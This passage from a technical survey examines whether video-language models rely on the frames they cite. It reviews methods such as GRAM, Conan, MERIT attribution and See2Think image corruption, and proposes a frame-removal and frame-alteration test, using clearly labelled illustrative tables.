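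The timestamp reward has the same limitation as the training data in *Chain-of-Frames*: it checks whether the cited moments are relevant, not whether the model used them. In the Visa example, a model may already know roughly how many transactions Visa handles. Hiding the number on the screen would show whether Video-R2 needs it.

### Feeding the most attended tokens back in

*Know-Show* (Sugandhika, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 2,500 questions that require both an answer and its location in the video. In the questions about people, the model has to say who performs an action, give a time during the action and draw a box around the person. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a valid time in 79.3 percent of cases but got both the time and the box right in only 20.1 percent. Humans got both right in 82.0 percent.

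The researchers also propose a method called GRAM, which needs no training. Whenever the model starts a new reasoning step, GRAM averages that token's attention over all layers and heads, selects the most attended video tokens and feeds copies of them back into the model. It also inserts a written timestamp before each frame. Their ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B separates the two changes (the figures are percentages of questions with both parts correct):

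| Version | Person | Object | Person and object | Action and its time, within 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 15.7 |
| Selected tokens only | 9.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| Timestamps only | 18.2 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Both | 26.6 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 23.7 |

On its own, feeding back selected tokens helped only with people. The combination did much better, but the score in the last column is uncertain because the main results list 11.8 percent for the same test, which is below the original model's score. All versions scored zero when they had to locate both hands and an object.

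There are reasons to doubt that the selected tokens are the evidence for each step, although Sugandhika and colleagues describe the step as grounded in them. Plain averages of attention barely beat random scores in the earlier comparison on single images, and some tokens attract attention whatever the model is writing. GRAM also selects the tokens before the model writes the step, so they may influence the step but can't be a record of what the model used to write it.

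The ablation only adds tokens. As a control, an experimenter could feed back the same number of randomly chosen video tokens. If accuracy rose just as much, the choice of tokens wouldn't matter. To test whether the answer depends on the evidence in the chosen tokens, the experimenter would also have to block the originals, since the model can still attend to them without the copies.

### Models that request frames

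Some models start with a few frames and retrieve more while they reason. *Conan* (Ouyang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this. The model starts with 16 evenly spaced frames. In each round it labels the frames as evidence, context or irrelevant, reasons about them, and then either answers or retrieves up to eight more frames, at random or from particular parts of the video. The evaluation allows three rounds, so the model sees at most 32 frames before it answers.

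During training, correct answers earn extra rewards if the model labels frames correctly and requests relevant ones, as determined by relevance scores in an existing dataset. The rewards therefore train the model to identify which frames should matter for a question, but they don't measure which frames affected its answer.

Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 46.9 percent for the original model to 57.4 percent. A variant trained and tested without requests reached 55.2 percent, so 8.3 points of the 10.5-point gain don't depend on requests. Requests helped only when training included both additional rewards. Accuracy was 53.8 percent without the reward for labelling frames and 54.0 percent without the reward for relevant requests, both lower than for the variant without requests.

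Even the remaining 2.2 points could come from seeing more frames, regardless of which ones. A fairer comparison would give the other model the same number of randomly chosen frames. To test the quality of the selection, Ouyang and colleagues had several models choose up to 16 frames for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered best with Conan's choices. This shows that the frames contain useful evidence, but not that Conan itself uses them, because a different model answered the questions.

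The log of requests shows which frames the model received, and frames it never received can't have affected its answer. For an hour-long video, this rules out nearly every frame. The log doesn't show which of the 16 to 32 supplied frames mattered. To find out, an experimenter could intercept a request and return frames from another part of the video under the expected timestamps. If the model gives the same answer as often as before, it didn't need the frames it requested.

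### Scoring frames at the answer

Attribution can provide evidence of which frames a model uses without relying on the model's own account. In *Lost in Adaptation*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use attribution to compare a video model before and after a repair. They argue that training a language model to accept video weakens its reasoning about time. Their repair method, MERIT, mixes attention parameters from the original language model back into the video model. In InternVL3-8B, 9 of the 28 layers take most of these parameters from the original language model, and the rest keep mostly the video model's.

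They compute the frame scores at the position where the model writes the letter of its answer, with its own reasoning trace held fixed by teacher forcing. The quantity they explain is the margin between the logit of the chosen option *c* and that of its strongest competitor:

$$s = z(c) - \max_{c' \ne c} z(c')$$

If the logits for options A, B and C are 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the margin is 1.5. To score a frame *τ*, they multiply each entry *v* of its visual tokens by the margin's sensitivity to that entry, then add up the absolute values:

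$$I_\tau = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{frame } \tau}\left|\,v\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial v}\,\right|$$

The method measures sensitivity at the input to the language model, so it credits frame 5 even if that frame's information reaches the answer through the tokens of frame 8. The gradient also includes the effect of visual information carried in the internal vectors of the trace. But it is computed with the words of the trace held fixed, so it leaves out a frame's influence on which words the model chose.

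Taking absolute values removes the sign. A frame that counts against the chosen answer can therefore score as high as one that supports it.

Finally, Fu and colleagues rescale the scores separately for each model and video:

$$\tilde I_\tau = \frac{I_\tau - \min I}{\max I - \min I}$$

The main example comes from Video-Holmes, a benchmark of questions about suspense films. The model must identify the cause of a victim's death. The original model's scores were concentrated on a phone call, and it wrongly attributed the death to delayed help. The repaired model gave more weight to two moments far apart in the film, when someone restrains the victim and when the victim later lies motionless. It correctly inferred a killing that the film never shows directly.

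The rescaling limits what this comparison can show. The highest frame always gets 1 and the lowest always gets 0, even if the model hardly used the video. Raw scores of 9, 5 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do raw scores of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01. A frame's rescaled score can also change when its raw score doesn't, as in these made-up numbers for the film:

| Frame | Original model, raw | Original model, rescaled | Repaired model, raw | Repaired model, rescaled |
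|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 8 | 1.00 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Victim restrained | 3 | 0.29 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Background scene | 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 |

The repaired model appears to rely half as much on the phone call, although the margin is just as sensitive to it as before. Publishing the raw scores would help, but the two models' logits may differ in scale, so the change in the answer's log-probability after removing the phone call would be easier to compare.

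The two models also gave different answers in this example, so the original model's scores explain why it chose delayed help, while the repaired model's explain why it chose the killing. The scores would probably differ somewhat even if both models used frames in the same way. Scoring the same option in both models, with the same text before it, would remove this problem.

Fu and colleagues present four examples, all from InternVL3-8B on Video-Holmes. In two of them, the repaired model corrects an error: the phone call, and a film in which the original model blamed an unlocked door instead of an ignored scream. Both models answer the other two correctly, but Fu and colleagues say the repaired model's evidence spans a longer series of events. Four selected examples can't show how common this pattern is. Across all of Video-Holmes, the repair raised accuracy from 36.5 to 37.2 percent, or by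 about 13 of the 1,837 questions that Ouyang and colleagues report. Measuring the spread of raw scores across the frames in every question would show whether the shift is general.

### Corrupting intermediate images

Some models edit an image as they reason, for example by adding a line to a diagram or marking an object, and then continue reasoning with the edited image. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models use these edited images by corrupting them. Each of the 1,200 problems starts from an input image, so the results don't cover video, but the same method would work well for testing whether a model uses the frames it cites.

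In one condition, the model reasons in text alone. In another, it specifies edits but never sees them carried out. The third returns the edited image, and the fourth returns a natural-looking image that is wrong in a way that matters for the question. The table gives overall accuracy in percent:

| Model | Text only | Edits planned but not shown | Edited image returned | Corrupted image returned |
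|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

The edited images improved accuracy only for o3, by 0.3 points over text alone, but corrupting them lowered every model's accuracy by 0.9 to 4.5 points. On problems with 3D scenes, accuracy fell by 5 points for GPT-5.5 and by 13 to 20 for the other models. A model can therefore depend on an image that doesn't improve its answers, so Yan and colleagues distinguish an image's usefulness from the model's dependence on it.

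The losses may understate that dependence, because many of the supposedly correct images were also faulty. A judging model scored how faithfully the images carried out the requested edits, and the average was about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same judge read each trace and rated whether the later reasoning used information from the edited image, so the ratings can be compared with the effect of corruption. In 3D scenes, corruption lowered the score more when the judge saw more use of the image, by 3.5 points for no use, 10.3 for partial use and 15.5 for full use. Over all problems, the score rose by 2.3 points for no use and fell by 3.4 for partial use and 3.1 for full use, so apparent full use was no better a sign of dependence than partial use. How reliably the text shows dependence on the image evidently varies with the type of problem.

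Corruption also changed 32.7 to 54.2 percent of the answers, depending on the model. Accuracy changed far less, since many answers switched from one wrong option to another or from wrong to right. It's hard to say how many of these changes the corruption caused, because models often answer differently when run twice on the same input, and the main results don't include a repeat with the same image. A test of cited frames would need that repeat as a baseline.

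### Reasoning in hidden states

All the methods for checking citations need text. *VideoLVR* (October 2026) does part of its reasoning in hidden states, the vectors inside the network, instead of in words. That part has no sentence that names a frame, no conclusion to compare with the answer, and no original text to score by teacher forcing. Any explanation the model writes covers only some of its reasoning.

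Removing a frame and comparing the answers would still work, as would tracing gradients from the answer to the frames. An experimenter with access to the model's internals could also run the model without frame 5 and insert the hidden reasoning vectors from the original run. If this restores the original answer, information from frame 5 probably reached the answer through those vectors. This resembles keeping a written trace after removing the frames, but nobody can read the vectors, so the test could show that frame 5 mattered to the hidden reasoning without showing what the model took from it.

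### A test for a cited frame

Suppose a model is given eight frames from a street camera and asked whether the traffic light was red or green when a van crossed. The model writes that frame 5 shows the van passing a red light, and answers "red". Frame 6, which it doesn't mention, shows almost the same scene.

An experimenter would run the model on the original video and four altered versions. The first has no frame 5, the second has no frame 6, and the third has neither. In the fourth, frame 5 shows the same scene with a green light. The model should write a new trace each time, because the sentence about the red light in the original trace would give away the answer. The experimenter would need to run each version several times, including the original, to separate the effect of the change from random variation. With 20 runs each, a fall from 19 "red" answers to 10 would be clear evidence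 of an effect, but a fall to 17 could be random variation.

Frame 5 could be replaced with a copy of an earlier frame in which neither the van nor the light is visible. Deleting frame 5 without replacing it would make frame 6 the new frame 5, and filling the gap with a copy of frame 6 would restore the evidence.

These made-up probabilities of answering "red" show what to expect from models that write the same citation but use different evidence:

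| What the answer depends on | Original video | Without frame 5 | Without frame 6 | Without both | Green light in frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Either frame | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Frame 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Neither frame | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the answer changes only when frame 5 is removed, the citation is right. If it changes only when frame 6 is removed, the model used a similar frame and named the wrong one. If the model still answers "red" with either or both frames removed, it needs neither, so its citation doesn't explain its answer.

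If removing either frame lowers the probability, the model may need both frames, as it would for a question about movement, or any gap in the video may lower the probability. Removing a frame unrelated to the question, such as one of an empty street, would distinguish between these explanations.

Changing the light to green is the most informative edit because a model that uses the frame should change its answer to "green". Removing the frame can only make the model less certain, and it may do so merely by disturbing the model. A disturbance is much less likely to move the answer consistently to "green". With more than two options, a switch to an answer that neither the original nor the altered frame supports would suggest that the edit confused the model.

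### Why an honest citation can look false

A model that can use either frame 5 or frame 6 gives the same answers when one of them is removed as a model that uses neither. Its citation of frame 5 is accurate, because the frame supports the answer and the model uses it when it is present. But frame 6 provides the same evidence, so a tester who removed only frame 5 would see no change in the answer and wrongly conclude that the citation was false.

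This is likely to happen often in video. Wijayasingha's search showed that a clip can contain several separate sets of frames that each support the same prediction. Removing one frame breaks at most one of these sets. Dense sampling makes the problem worse, because a red light that lasts three seconds appears in three frames at one frame per second and in six frames at two frames per second.

Removing all the frames that show the light solves the problem, but it shows only that the model needs to see the light in some frame, not that frame 5 had a special role. When several frames show the same fact, citing one of them may mean only that the model needed to see the fact somewhere. Changing the light in frame 5 alone makes the frames conflict, so the model may answer either way. Making the light green in every frame gives a clearer result, but again only for the frames as a group.

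The new traces also show whether the model's citations match the frames. If the model cites frame 6 for the red light after frame 5 is removed, its citations follow the available evidence, even though its answer stays the same. If frame 5 is replaced with an empty street and the model still writes that the frame shows a red light, the citation is false, whatever the answer. If the light in frame 5 is changed to green, a model that reports a green light in frame 5 and a red one in frame 6 has read both frames, and its final answer shows which one it relied on.
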